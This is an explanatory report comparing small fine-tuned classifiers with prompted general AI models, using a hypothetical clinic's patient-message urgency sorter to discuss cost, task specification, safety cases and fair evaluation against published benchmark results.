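# Training small task-specific models instead of prompting a general frontier model

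## A general model with instructions, or a small model trained for one task

An organisation that needs AI for a single job can use a wrapped general model or train a small task-specific model. A general model is a large model trained on broad data that can attempt almost any task described in words. Wrapping confines it to the job with instructions, filters and limits on its tools. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output (most are also called weights). A small task-specific model is trained to do the one defined task and usually has fewer than ten billion parameters.

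Engineers have mostly compared general and task-specific models on accuracy, speed and price. The choice also matters for AI safety, because a model that can only sort letters might have firmer limits than a general model instructed to sort them, and might be easier for an outsider to check. How far this is true depends on how the developer builds the small model, and the organisation may have to accept lower quality, more upkeep and less convenience.

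### A clinic's messages

A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000,000 messages a year from its patients and wants software to label each one as urgent, prescription, appointment, test result or other. About 0.5% of the messages are urgent, which is 5,000 a year, or roughly 14 of the some 2,700 that arrive each day. The main danger is that the software gives an urgent message another label. "Can I get my inhaler refilled, been on it every hour since last night" looks like a prescription request, and if the software labels it as one, it may sit in a queue for two days. Software that missed one urgent message in twenty would mislabel 250 a year. These errors would barely lower overall accuracy, since software that never used the urgent label could be right 99.5% of the time.

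Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, runs something close to this in northern California. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes software that processed 4.7 million patient messages in five months of 2023, using 31 possible labels, so that staff could deal with many of them before they reached a doctor's inbox. It marked 7.6% for expedited review. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three doctors read 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and found a hazard in 8.2%. That study left out purely administrative messages, while the clinic's 0.5% counts every message and assumes a stricter meaning of urgent, so the three figures are not comparable.

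### The sorter as a set of instructions

To build the sorter on a general model, somebody at the clinic writes a prompt. They define the five labels, explain what counts as urgent, specify how to handle a message that fits two labels, and tell the model to reply with only one label. They may also add a few example messages with the right answers. This involves no training, but the clinic still needs a set of messages labelled by nurses to check how well the prompt works.

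The company that owns the model runs it on its own machines. When a patient's message arrives, the clinic's software adds the instructions and sends both to that company through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model produces its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the clinic's software reads the answer and puts the message in a queue. To prevent rambling replies, the clinic can use constrained decoding, a method described in Anthropic's technical documentation page *Structured outputs*, which holds the model's output to a format the clinic has fixed in advance. This guarantees a valid label, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

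The provider charges by the token. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) calculated the cost of a job much like the clinic's, sorting news articles into four topics. The instructions and article together came to about 106 tokens. At OpenAI's January 2026 prices for GPT-4o, an older model, sorting a million articles would cost $276. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the input to 357 tokens per article, which increases the cost.

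### The sorter as a trained model

To train the small model, nurses first read old messages and give each the correct label. Kaiser's developers used more than 20,000 labelled messages. If the clinic picked 20,000 at random, only about 100 would be urgent, so it would have to search for more urgent ones.

Next the clinic downloads a base model, the already trained model it will build on. This must be an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and change its parameters. A common choice for sorting is an encoder, a fairly small model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The developer adds a final layer that converts those numbers into a score for each of the five labels. The result is an encoder classifier, which can only choose among fixed labels.

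The next step is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of the task. The training program runs a message through the model, compares the scores with the nurse's label, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for every message. Fine-tuning does not take long. Valdes Gonzalez allowed up to four passes through the data and typically got the best results within the first. The developer holds back one set of labelled messages for choosing between versions of the model and another for the final test.

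If nurses have little time to label messages, the clinic can use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a more powerful teacher model. A general model would label 100,000 old messages, and the small model would train on those labels, including any that are wrong.

The finished model is a file that the clinic can run on a computer in its own building or on a small rented server. When a message arrives, the model returns five scores in one step, perhaps 0.71 for prescription, 0.22 for urgent and very little for the rest. The clinic can send any message that scores above 0.10 for urgent to a nurse, even if another label scores higher, and lower that threshold if nurses find they are missing cases. A prompted general model often returns less information. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the general models returned only a yes or no on whether a message was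 hazardous, so the researchers had no scores to which they could apply a threshold.

Here the clinic pays for computing time. Valdes Gonzalez ran the news sorter on a rented server with two processors and two gigabytes of memory, at $53 per million seconds. The slowest encoder took about a fifth of a second per article, so a million articles cost $10.44. That figure assumes the server is kept busy. The clinic's million messages a year would take only about 55 hours to process, and keeping the same server running all year at the same rate would cost around $1,670, more than the GPT-4o bill. Neither estimate includes pay for the nurses who label messages or the engineer who maintains the system.

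### From one model per task to prompting, and partly back

Between about 2018 and 2020, developers usually trained a separate model for each task. They commonly downloaded BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018, added a final layer and fine-tuned a copy for the task. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough model could attempt a task from a description and a few examples in the prompt. Once companies sold access to such models, a team with no training data could have a working classifier in an afternoon, and prompting replaced much of the older practice, but not all of it. Kaiser's software, which went live in 2022, did not use the newer large language models.

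Interest in small models returned in 2025 and 2026, partly because AI agents repeatedly call a model for similar small steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argued that small models should do most of that work. Other work, such as *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), was motivated by safety as well as cost.

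### Small, specialised and narrow

"Small", "specialised" and "narrow" mean different things, though people who argue about this choice often use them interchangeably. A small model has relatively few parameters. A specialised model has become better in a particular field through training. A narrow model can do little beyond its task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples of narrow models systems that rank web search results, classify animal species or play chess.

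A small model isn't necessarily narrow. A chat model with seven billion parameters can translate a menu or draft a complaint to the council. A very large general model with extra training on medical text is specialised, but it is neither small nor narrow. Michaud and colleagues point out that most models built for one domain are fine-tuned general models, so a vendor's "medical model" may well be able to write software too. Narrow models can also be large. A system for ranking search results may have billions of parameters and do nothing but rank. A narrow model can even be worse at its one task than a general model. Valdes Gonzalez trained an encoder called RoBERTa to label film reviews as positive or negative, the only answers it can give. It was right on 94.8% of reviews, against 96.5% for the general model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in its prompt.

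The clinic's encoder classifier is narrow as installed, because its last layer has five outputs. But the layers underneath came from a base model trained on a wide range of text, and fine-tuning on patient messages does not erase all of what they learned. Somebody with a copy of the file could replace the last layer and train the model for a different purpose, with a considerable head start. If the clinic had instead fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter chat model to reply with a label, that model might keep most of its old abilities, and only the fine-tuning would restrict its replies to the five labels.

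### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the argument relies on two terms from safety engineering. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions and inputs under which a system should work safely. For a self-driving car, it covers such things as road layout, speed limits and weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). The clinic's domain might be written messages in English, without photographs, from registered adult patients. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The clinic's objective might be a yearly limit on urgent messages that fail to reach a nurse. Its evidence would be mainly test results, and its scope would be the domain above.

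Supporters of small models point out that the general model behind the clinic's sorter can also write code and give advice on drug doses, and that a person who gets past the instructions and filters may reach those abilities. A classifier with five outputs can do neither. The sorter's job is also small enough to write down and test thoroughly, whereas general models, as Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, have no defined operating domain to test against. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that the way developers build general-purpose systems can be too complex for established assurance methods, which engineers designed for particular contexts. The clinic's own model also stays as it was when tested until the clinic changes it, while a provider can update a general model on its own schedule. Michaud and colleagues justify their research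 partly on the grounds that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify, but their experiments deal with how to make narrow models and do not test whether such models are safer.

Supporters of general models reply that judging urgency requires understanding what people write, which varies widely. Of the messages that Basu and colleagues collected, 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scenarios scripted by doctors. A general model has learned from far more language than any clinic could label. Broad training may even be necessary for some narrow skills. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial puzzle about whether a selected group of 16 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. When the training data also included four easier puzzles, each using a quarter of those digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard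 one, but none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples when trained on it alone. The researchers call their task "fairly contrived", and the result counts mainly against training a small model from scratch, since an encoder such as BERT has already had broad training.

Supporters of the general model can reply that constrained decoding holds a wrapped model to the same five labels, so what reaches the clinic's queues is equally restricted under either design. On this view, the assessment should cover the whole arrangement, including the nurses, the queues and the filters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) takes that approach and applies a single method to both narrow and general-purpose AI. A fixed set of outputs can also be a weakness, because the classifier assigns one of the five labels even to a message unlike anything in its training data. If the clinic wants a sixth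 label for suicidal thoughts, it can add a sentence to a general model's prompt the same day, but a trained model needs new examples and another round of training and testing.

Basu and colleagues tested both designs on the same 2,000 messages, 165 of which described a hazard. GPT-5.5, prompted to put safety first, caught 53 of the 165 and raised 252 false alarms. A simple trained classifier based on word frequencies caught 160, but it also flagged 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. No tool or combination caught 80% of the hazards while clearing 80% of the harmless messages, which was the researchers' standard for working without a doctor. The trained classifiers had only 570 messages to learn from and the general models had no training on the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design would do better after a serious effort. With error rates like these, a clinic using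 either design would need staff to read the flagged messages.

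## Writing down the task and judging whether it is narrow enough

Before the clinic compares any models, it should write a task specification of about a page, stating what the sorter receives, what it may return and the consequences of its mistakes. The specification shows whether the job suits a small model. It is also a first draft of the operational design domain, which the developer later refines with data. The clinic's specification might look like this.

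| Line | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | One written message in English from a registered adult patient, without photographs or other attachments |
| Permitted outputs | Exactly one of urgent, prescription, appointment, test result or other. If two labels fit, urgent wins; otherwise, the label whose queue staff answer sooner |
| Cost of each kind of error | One missed urgent message counts as much as 100 unnecessary checks by a nurse. A mix-up between two other labels counts as one check |
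| Volume | 1,000,000 messages a year, about 2,700 a day |
| How often the rules change | The clinic reviews the definitions twice a year and expects to keep the five labels |
| Labelled examples | None yet. Nurses can label 20,000, and the archive holds about 5,000 urgent messages for each past year, all unmarked |
| Inputs outside the scope | The software sends them to a nurse without a label |

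Every restriction on the inputs leaves messages that someone has to sort by hand. At Kaiser Permanente, Liu and colleagues found that 8.3% of messages had attachments. If the clinic's patients attached files at the same rate, excluding those messages would leave nurses with 83,000 a year to sort. Ordinary software can enforce most of the restrictions by looking for a file, detecting the language and checking the date of birth on the account. It can't tell who is typing, so a daughter using her father's login would pass every check.

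The rule for messages that fit two labels matters because such messages can be common. Kaiser's software, which can give a message several labels, gave two or more to 29.2% of messages. About 41% of the messages it marked for expedited review also had the medication label. The clinic allows only one label, so without a rule many of its urgent messages could reasonably go to the prescription queue. Kaiser's software also found no label for 22% of messages. The clinic would put such messages in an "other" queue, which somebody has to read.

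### Putting a number on a missed urgent message

Whether the sorter should send a message to a nurse depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Suppose missing an urgent message is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary check, and the model gives a probability *p* that a message is urgent. The expected harm is *p* × *r* without a check and 1 − *p* with one, so a check is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 100, the threshold is about 0.01. A threshold of 0.10 would imply that missing an urgent message is only nine times as bad as an unnecessary check. This calculation assumes the model's scores are close to the true probabilities.

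The best ratio also depends on how rare the hazard is. One system that Basu and colleagues tested was trained with a penalty 25 times heavier for a missed hazard than for a false alarm. It caught 154 of the 165 hazards but flagged 1,674 of the 1,835 harmless messages. About one message in twelve described a hazard, and at that rate, with a 25-to-1 ratio, flagging everything incurs a smaller total penalty than flagging nothing. At the clinic only one message in 200 is urgent, so a model that could barely tell urgent messages from the rest would do best under the same ratio by flagging almost none. That is still true at 100 to 1, so the clinic also needs a yearly limit on missed urgent messages.

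### Rules that the label doesn't state

The nurses need definitions that any two of them would apply the same way. Before settling their disagreements, the three doctors in Basu's study scored 0.82 for agreement on whether a message described a hazard. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinic can run a similar check before it builds anything, by having two nurses label the same 500 messages and rewriting the definitions wherever they disagree.

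Unwritten rules especially cause trouble for prompted models. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 46 test sets from published research and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, a commercial model that takes a question with a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each. Jev, which had no training on the tasks, did worse than the original method on 34 test sets. The researchers attributed 18 of these shortfalls mainly to a convention that the label's name didn't state. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, the annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave that label to 150 of the test posts, while Jev applied it literally and gave it to 85.

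Writing the conventions down helps somewhat. Adding sentences that stated them raised Jev's score by an average of 2.5 points, while a full search for better questions, guided by labelled examples, added 14.4. The clinic should expect the messages its nurses label to show some of what they mean by "urgent" that written conventions don't capture.

### Which answers favour which design

A fixed set of outputs makes it possible to train a small classifier, but it also makes the task easier for a prompted model. Jev matched or beat the published method on five of the six test sets with two possible labels, and on none of the five with more than 300 labels. It did best where a label's name alone made clear when to apply it, which is true of four of the clinic's labels but not of "urgent".

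A small model is better suited to a task whose rules rarely change. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a trained classifier has to infer the policy from examples, so changing the policy means retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read the policy each time they classify something. OpenAI recommends them where rules change quickly, distinctions are subtle, examples are few and speed matters less than the quality of the label. It also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, which is credible because OpenAI is promoting the alternative. Few organisations have rules that never change. Kaiser, for example, extended its sorter from adults' messages to children's five months after launch, and updated it bimonthly.

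The number of labelled examples needed varies widely between tasks. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained small models on growing sets of labels until they overtook prompted general models. This took 30 to 40 labels on four tasks with between four and fourteen categories, about 350 on three tasks with two categories, and 4,250 on answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The general models in that study are now old. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found that an encoder needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. On another set of requests, it never clearly overtook Jev, even with all the training data. The clinic's 20,000 labels look ample by comparison, provided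 enough of them are for urgent messages.

High volume favours a small model because labelling and testing take much the same effort for ten thousand messages a year as for a million. Answers that people can check quickly also help, since nurses can then label more examples and spot mistakes sooner. Open-ended requests, long chains of reasoning and tasks that depend on wide knowledge favour the general model. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that fine-tuning mostly improved models on the kinds of task they had trained on and could not supply knowledge that the base model lacked. For example, a reader might miss the danger in "started the antibiotic Tuesday, still on warfarin, bruises all up my arms" without knowing that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect.

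### The argument from what agents do all day

The best-known argument for small models concerns agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and act on its replies. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes an agent as a "heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway to a language model". Its developer writes prompts that confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, so most calls are for the same few tasks. The paper argues that a small model fine-tuned on those calls should be good enough and cheaper to run. It also helps if the model has learned a single format, because other software has to read its replies. An agent can use a different model for each kind of call, so the developer can keep a general model for the hard ones.

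Belcak and colleagues estimated what share of the language model calls in three open-source agents small models could handle. Their estimates were about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer from screenshots. They listed what each agent uses a language model for and judged which uses were routine. In MetaGPT, they thought small models could write standard code and templated documents, but that system design and debugging would need a large model at first. They did not count calls or test any replacements, so the percentages are informed guesses.

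Their procedure for converting an agent has six steps:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model, apart from direct conversation with users, including the prompts, replies and tool calls. Encrypt the records and limit who can see them.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal, medical and other sensitive information.
3. Use clustering software, which groups similar items, to find the tasks that recur.
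4. Choose a small base model for each task, considering its abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune the model on that task's examples, with distillation from the large model if useful.
6. Retrain the small models from time to time on new records, along with the router, the component that decides which model gets each call.

The clinic could start with a prompted general model and follow the same steps, skipping the third because it has only one task. It would collect 10,000 messages in four days and 100,000 in just over five weeks. But only about 50 of the 10,000 and 500 of the 100,000 would be urgent, and the labels would include the general model's mistakes. None of the six steps sets a standard the small model must meet before it replaces the general model, so the clinic would have to take that standard from its own specification.

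One of three opposing views that Belcak and colleagues consider is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language better. They reply that studies of model size usually hold the design constant and leave out fine-tuning, that it is practical to give a small model extra computation per answer, and that agents break problems into parts too simple to need broad understanding. The last reply assumes the point in dispute, and it doesn't help the clinic much, since judging whether a message is urgent is hard to break into simpler parts.

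Another objection is that large providers can run models more cheaply because they keep their machines busy and share the cost of skilled staff. The paper accepts that this depends on the case, and that general models may stay dominant because the industry has already invested so much in them. Alexei Novikov, a reader, wrote in a letter on NVIDIA's page of replies that some people expect reasoning models to replace these step-by-step workflows. If one model planned and carried out a whole job, there would be fewer separate calls to hand to small models.

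The paper says that its views are the authors' own. Still, NVIDIA sells the chips that run both kinds of model, and the paper cites NVIDIA's small models as evidence and its Dynamo software in reply to the objection about cost.

### A test on a working system

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the idea on Wactorz, an open-source system that controls devices in homes and offices. Wactorz makes five kinds of model call: sorting a request into one of four types, choosing an action label, turning a command into device instructions, planning an automation and writing code. The researchers ran 280 cases through seven downloadable models that they had not fine-tuned and two models that Anthropic hosts. NVIDIA supplied the hardware through an academic grant.

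The best all-round downloadable model, Gemma4 26B, did not differ statistically significantly from Claude Sonnet 5 except in writing code, where it scored 80% against 100%. But its 26 billion parameters put it well above the usual limit for a small model. The best models under ten billion parameters roughly equalled Sonnet 5 on the two sorting jobs, which had only 36 and 28 cases. They scored lower on device instructions, at 82% against 99%, and on planning, at 52% against 84%. This fits the rule that small models are better suited to tasks with fixed outputs, although fine-tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

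Some requests in the experiment were out of scope because they named devices that the building didn't have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B, one of the smaller models, acted on 87% of them. Another, Qwen3.5 0.8B, returned an empty list for every command, so it avoided wrong actions but also failed to carry out valid commands. Limiting the output to real devices would not have solved the problem, because 53 of the 70 mistaken instructions already named a device in the building. The clinic's classifier also has to pick a label, even for an out-of-scope message, so a separate check must run first and send such messages, for example one in Polish, to a nurse.

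### Answering follow-up questions

Suppose the clinic also wants software to answer the short questions patients send after an appointment, such as "can I take it with food" or "is 6.1 bad". This looks like another narrow task. The questions are similar, they arrive in large numbers, and the archive contains many staff replies that could serve as training examples.

The clinic can't list the acceptable replies on the line for permitted outputs, and "yes, with food" may be right for one medicine and wrong for another. The line for inputs must also include the patient's record, because "it" refers to something in that record. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, the software Stanford Medicine tested for drafting replies gave GPT-4 the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The trial excluded messages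 that were not in English, had an attachment or came from somebody writing for the patient. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first did the narrow part of the job, which was sorting each message into one of four categories.

Sometimes neither the patient's message nor the record contains the information the doctor needs. A patient who asks for a COVID-19 antiviral, for example, may not say when the symptoms began, which the doctor needs to know before prescribing it. *Using large language model to guide patients* gives this example and cites a review of five million messages in which about 30% of exchanges had three or more messages. The software would therefore have to ask follow-up questions and use the answers.

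The clinic could still separate out a narrow task. Nurses might write 40 standard replies, on matters such as fasting before a blood test or getting a copy of a letter, and a small model would either choose one or pass the question to a nurse. The model would then have only 41 permitted outputs, and a nurse could check each choice in seconds. Before training a model, the clinic could have nurses go through a few hundred old questions to find out how many the standard replies would cover.

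## Comparing the small model's quality with a prompted general model

Once the specification is written, the clinic knows which errors matter most. It then has to test both designs on its own messages to find out which makes fewer of those errors. Published comparisons are only a rough guide, because many compare a carefully trained small model with an old general model given a hurried prompt, and a few do the opposite.

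### Running a fair comparison

Both models should sort the same messages, none of them used to train the small model or adjust the prompt. The clinic might start with 200 urgent messages and 2,000 ordinary ones, though a safety test may need more. The ordinary messages should be a random sample, so that the clinic can estimate how many of the 995,000 that arrive each year each model would wrongly flag. Finding 200 urgent messages by random sampling would mean reading about 40,000 messages, so the clinic could instead use, for example, those that staff escalated at the time. It shouldn't use the general model to find them, because the test would then leave out the urgent messages that this model misses.

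The labels in the test set can also be wrong. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model with four commercial ones at sorting documents by the kind of sensitive information they contain. Two reviewers rechecked 200 of the test documents. The fine-tuned model disagreed with the official label on 25 of them, and the reviewers concluded that the label was wrong in 15 of those cases. If the clinic's nurses reread disputed messages, they should reread every message where either model disagrees with the label, and they should not know which model gave which answer.

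The general model should be one the clinic could buy today, and somebody should spend time improving its prompt. They can try a version on labelled development messages, read the mistakes, rewrite it and try again. This work can change which model scores higher. Šuppa and Kopčan tested the commercial model Jev on social media posts labelled by the writer's stance. With a question based on the original paper's definitions, Jev scored 60.7 out of 100. An automated search for better questions, using 500 labelled examples and a validation set, raised that to 77.0. An encoder fine-tuned on the same 500 examples scored 69.8, which is higher than Jev's score before the search but lower than its score after. A typical search cost $1.66 and took 11 minutes.

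The clinic should also use constrained decoding to restrict the general model's output to the five labels. Otherwise the test may count a misspelt label as a misjudged message. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) required seven general models to reply in a fixed format. Across all 25 systems in their experiment, only nine of 7,925 decisions were invalid.

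The developer should tune the small model with the same care, trying more than one encoder and choosing the threshold for "urgent" on the development messages. The comparison should also include a very simple classifier based on word frequencies, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* did for the urgency of patient messages. If the encoder can't beat that classifier, the training has probably gone wrong.

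One run of each model isn't enough to compare them. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) trained an encoder five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Its score on a six-label task ranged from 0.639 to 0.757. Hosted models vary too. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of them low-confidence labels.

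### Choosing a score and allowing for chance

Most of these papers report F1, which combines precision and recall. For the urgent label, precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent messages that the model flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of all the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

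F1 can be higher for the sorter that is worse for the clinic. Suppose a cautious sorter flags 45,000 messages a year and catches 4,500 of the 5,000 urgent ones, while a strict sorter flags 4,000 and catches 3,000. Their F1 scores for the urgent label are 0.18 and 0.67. But under the clinic's specification, one missed urgent message is as bad as 100 unnecessary checks, so the cautious sorter's errors are equivalent to 90,500 unnecessary checks a year and the strict sorter's to 201,000. It is better to compare how many urgent messages each design misses when both send nurses the same number of messages. If the general model returns only a label, the developer can adjust the small model's threshold until it flags as many messages as the general model.

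The clinic then has to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose the small model catches 184 of the 200 urgent test messages and the general model catches 176. If both catch the same 170, the small model alone catches 14 and the general model alone catches six, so the comparison depends on those 20 messages. The small model is four percentage points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. Because that range includes zero, the clinic can't yet say which model is better.

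Bezerra and Amancio calculated such intervals with a paired bootstrap. A program randomly draws items from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. It then scores both systems on the new set and records the difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Because both systems are scored on the same items in every draw, an unusually hard set of items isn't mistaken for a weakness in one of them.

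### Recent comparisons on tasks with fixed labels

The table compares the best trained model with the best prompted general model tested on each of nine test sets. The two rows for security documents instead use the best commercial model, although the untuned version of the trained model scored higher. The security scores are percentages of correct answers, and the rest are F1 scores multiplied by 100. A positive lead means the trained model did better.

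| Task | Trained model | Prompted general model | Trained model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 94.8 | 96.5 | −1.6 |
| Phrases from film reviews, two labels | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| News topics, four labels | 94.6 | 91.4 | +3.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 labels | 99.4 | 98.8 | +0.6 |
| Security documents, synthetic, seven labels | 95.0 | 79.9 | +15.1 |
| Security documents, public data, four of the seven labels | 93.8 | 86.4 | +7.4 |
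| Reasons for citing a paper, six labels | 70.1 | 61.7 | +8.4 |
| Reasons for citing a paper, three labels | 85.2 | 75.8 | +9.4 |
| Customers who intend to leave, two labels | 65 | 94 | −29 |

The film, news and encyclopedia results come from Valdes Gonzalez, who trained encoders on between 25,000 and 560,000 examples per task and ran every configuration three times. Of the two general models, GPT-4o was old by February 2026, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a few months old. Valdes Gonzalez prompted both with a fixed template rather than a tuned prompt, with and without worked examples. The examples raised Claude's score on the film phrases from 91.8 to 94.4 but lowered it on news from 91.4 to 90.6, so tuning the prompt for each task might have added a point or two. Restricting replies to the allowed labels would probably have changed little, since the prompts already demanded a single label and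 GPT-4o's replies averaged one token. The encoders more likely led on news because they learned that dataset's boundaries between topics from its 120,000 examples.

Trained models had their biggest lead on the security documents, but that lead should also be discounted the most. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model well above the usual size limit for a small model, on 78,358 examples, about half of them synthetic text written by GPT-4. It labelled 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic test documents correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 75.4% and 79.9%. All four dated from 2025, and newer models were available by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. Dobrovolskyi gave them the same prompt used to train the Qwen model, without adjusting it for any of them.

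Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 86.3% with the same prompt, beating all four commercial models. The prompt or the synthetic documents probably suited Qwen, since it's unlikely to have understood the documents better than all four did. So 8.7 points is the better estimate of what fine-tuning added.

The task had 51 subcategories under the seven main labels, but GPT-5 also invented its own, such as "credentials.aws_access_key_id". It got 11.6% of the subcategories right, against 48.2% for the fine-tuned model. Constrained decoding would have prevented the invented names, but the gap of 15 to 20 points was on the main labels. There, GPT-5 flagged 122 of the 250 safe documents as sensitive, which accounted for more than half of its 231 errors. A prompt with a clearer definition of "safe" and a few examples of harmless documents that look dangerous might have removed many of these false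 alarms. The fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of such borderline cases.

On 500 documents from public sources, the fine-tuned model's lead over the best commercial model fell to 7.4 points. The documents included 100 medical transcriptions from a source that Dobrovolskyi had kept out of the training data. The fine-tuned model labelled 82 of them correctly and mislabelled the other 18 as personal information. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 100 right. So did the original Qwen model, which means fine-tuning had made it worse at labelling these transcriptions.

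The citation study makes a fairer comparison but doesn't include a current frontier model. Bezerra and Amancio compared fine-tuned encoders with eight open-weight general models of 8 to 20 billion parameters at classifying why one scientific paper cites another, for example to give background or to use its method. All were tested on the same items. Adding a definition and an example of each label raised the best general model, gpt-oss-20b, from 0.663 to 0.758 on the three-label task, but it still finished nine points behind the best encoder. The researchers couldn't restrict that model to valid labels, but it gave no invalid labels in more than 4,700 answers, so a restriction wouldn't have helped. A frontier model might have closed some of the gap. The six-label test had only 92 items, but the best encoder beat the best prompt in all five training runs.

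### When the trained model had too little to learn from

Weisser and Lukassen found the opposite in a November 2026 experiment. They used current general models, stated the labelling rule in the prompt and enforced the reply format. The task was to recognise customers who told a company's chatbot that they meant to leave. GPT-6.2 Sol reached an F1 of 0.94 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.97), while two trained classifiers scored 0.62 and 0.65.

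Much of the difference came from messages that name two companies. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means a lost customer for Swisscom and a new one for Salt, so the right label depends on which company is asking. On 81 such cases, GPT-6.2 Sol was right 94% of the time, while the trained classifiers were right 51% and 60% of the time. For a typical message of any other kind, the researchers estimated 94% accuracy for a trained classifier and 96% for a general model. A classifier that relies mainly on which words appear can't tell which company the customer is leaving. The clinic's messages pose the same problem when a patient writes "Mum's chest pain has gone but can I still get her tablets".

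But the trained classifiers were weak. Each learned from only about 250 examples. One used counts of words and word pairs, and the other put a simple classifier on top of an encoder that the researchers did not fine-tune. The messages have also been public since 2018, so the general models' training data may have included them. Weisser and Lukassen cite a test by Sauter and colleagues that was closer to real use, on transcripts of calls to a telecoms company. GPT-4 scored 0.95 with no examples in its prompt, and the company's own fine-tuned classifier scored 0.91, but only 28 of the calls were from customers who wanted to leave.

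The medical study closest to the clinic's task has the same weakness. Basu and colleagues trained their classifiers on only 570 messages, and the simple one caught far more hazards than GPT-5.5 by flagging almost every message. Their paper also contains a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 caught 32.1% of the hazards while clearing 86.3% of the harmless messages. When the researchers set the simple classifier's threshold to clear at least 80% of the harmless messages, it caught 30.3% of the hazards, and at 90% it caught 13.9%. At a similar number of false alarms, the classifier no longer leads, and GPT-5.5 is probably slightly ahead.

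The general models also differed greatly from one another. With the same safety-first prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught three of the 165 hazards, while GPT-5.5 caught 53. Showing the models eight similar messages with the doctors' labels didn't help much. GPT-5.5's false alarms fell from 252 to 205, but the number of hazards it caught also fell, from 53 to 43. Nobody tuned the prompt for each model, and the models returned no scores, so the study can't show whether Gemini recognised more hazards than it flagged.

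### How many labelled examples the small model needs

Pecher and colleagues compared eight language models on eight classification tasks and found that a specialised small model needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match a general one. With so few examples, results depend heavily on which ones the developer picks and on the random seed. When the researchers allowed for this variation, the number needed rose by 100% to 200%, to roughly 200 to 300.

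The average covers tasks that needed anywhere from a few dozen labels to more than 4,000, as the previous section described. Some of the tasks that needed the most had only two possible answers. One likely reason is that a general model often does well on yes-or-no questions, so the small model has to reach a higher score to match it. Matching today's stronger general models would probably take more labels.

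Quality also depends on the base model. Šuppa and Kopčan took 13 test configurations on which Jev had scored below a published method, and measured how much of that gap different approaches closed with the same 500 training labels. A fine-tuned encoder typically closed 59% of the gap, and a tuned set of questions for Jev closed 72%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, closed 97%. A larger base model seems to need fewer examples because it can already interpret more of the text. Beyond the 500 training labels, each approach used between 376 and 1,000 labelled examples to choose among versions.

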